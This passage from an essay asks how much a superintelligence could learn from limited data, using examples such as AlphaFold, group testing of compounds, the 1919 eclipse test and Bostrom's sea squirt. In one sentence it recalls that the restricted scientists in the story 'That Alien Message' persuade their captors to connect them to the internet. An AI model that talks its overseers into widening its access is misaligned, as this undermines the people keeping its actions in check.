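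Nobody has measured how far people are from the limit of what can be inferred from existing data, and the answer probably varies by field. AlphaFold shows that there was a lot left to find in protein data. When researchers trained language models with as much computing as would help, a fixed amount of text became as useful as about five times as much text would otherwise have been. That gain is far smaller than Yudkowsky's argument might suggest, though a better learning method could raise it. In the apple example, the frames don't contain the measurement that would separate the two theories. If existing results in particle physics don't separate its theories either, a superintelligence would need new results there too.

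### Choosing which experiments to run

A capable agent can gather new data instead of relying on what it is given. Amodei expects AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out, and invents new ways of measuring, rather than only analysing data more cleverly.

Good planning can make each experiment far more informative. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium, and a laboratory can test any mixture of them. A weak planner tests one compound at a time, while a strong planner tests half of them together, keeps whichever half contains the right one, and repeats. The table shows each planner's chance of naming the right compound, including by a lucky guess.

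| | Weak planner | Strong planner |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 tests | 1.1% | 100% |
| 999 tests | 100% | 100% |

Better planning adds nothing without tests, almost 99 percentage points with ten tests, and nothing with 999. Planning and tests are therefore complements when tests are scarce and substitutes when they are plentiful.

Planning can also save time. The laboratory could give each compound a different ten-digit binary number and test ten mixtures at once. The first mixture contains all the compounds with a 1 as their first digit, the second contains those with a 1 as their second digit, and so on. The ten results then give the digits of the right compound's number. This reduces ten rounds of testing to one, but the bacteria still take as long to grow.

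A theory can help an agent choose an experiment long before there is enough evidence to rely on it. General relativity implies that starlight passing close to the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice the value calculated from Newton's theory. In 1919, astronomers tested this by photographing stars during a solar eclipse. An agent that had thought of general relativity while watching an apple would know to observe starlight near the Sun next, and knowing that could be far more valuable than anything else it learned from the apple.

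The value of information is harder to separate from the value of processing power when an agent can choose its own observations, because part of the value of processing power is then the value of the information it lets the agent obtain. To vary processing power while keeping information fixed, we have to stop the agent from making that choice. The falling-apple example does this by giving a superintelligence only a webcam. The scientists in *That Alien Message* start out similarly restricted, but by the end of the story they have persuaded the senders to connect them to the internet, and they have read the senders' physics papers and had someone mix chemicals for them.

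### When more knowledge or intelligence isn't worth having

An agent that could gain more knowledge or intelligence wouldn't always want to. Bostrom notes that both can take time, effort and storage, and that some agents may have goals that involve not knowing certain things. He gives the sea squirt as an example of an agent that does better with less. As a larva it swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

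An agent also does not have to correct every flaw in its reasoning. If its probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker could offer it a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom points out that the agent may lose little by leaving the inconsistencies alone if it does not expect to meet such a bookmaker, or if it refuses all bets.

An agent that only had to catch falling apples would make the same decisions whether Newton or Einstein was right, so it shouldn't give up anything to find out. If it might one day launch satellites, it has a reason to care, and it would learn more about which theory is right by launching a clock than by continuing to watch apples fall.
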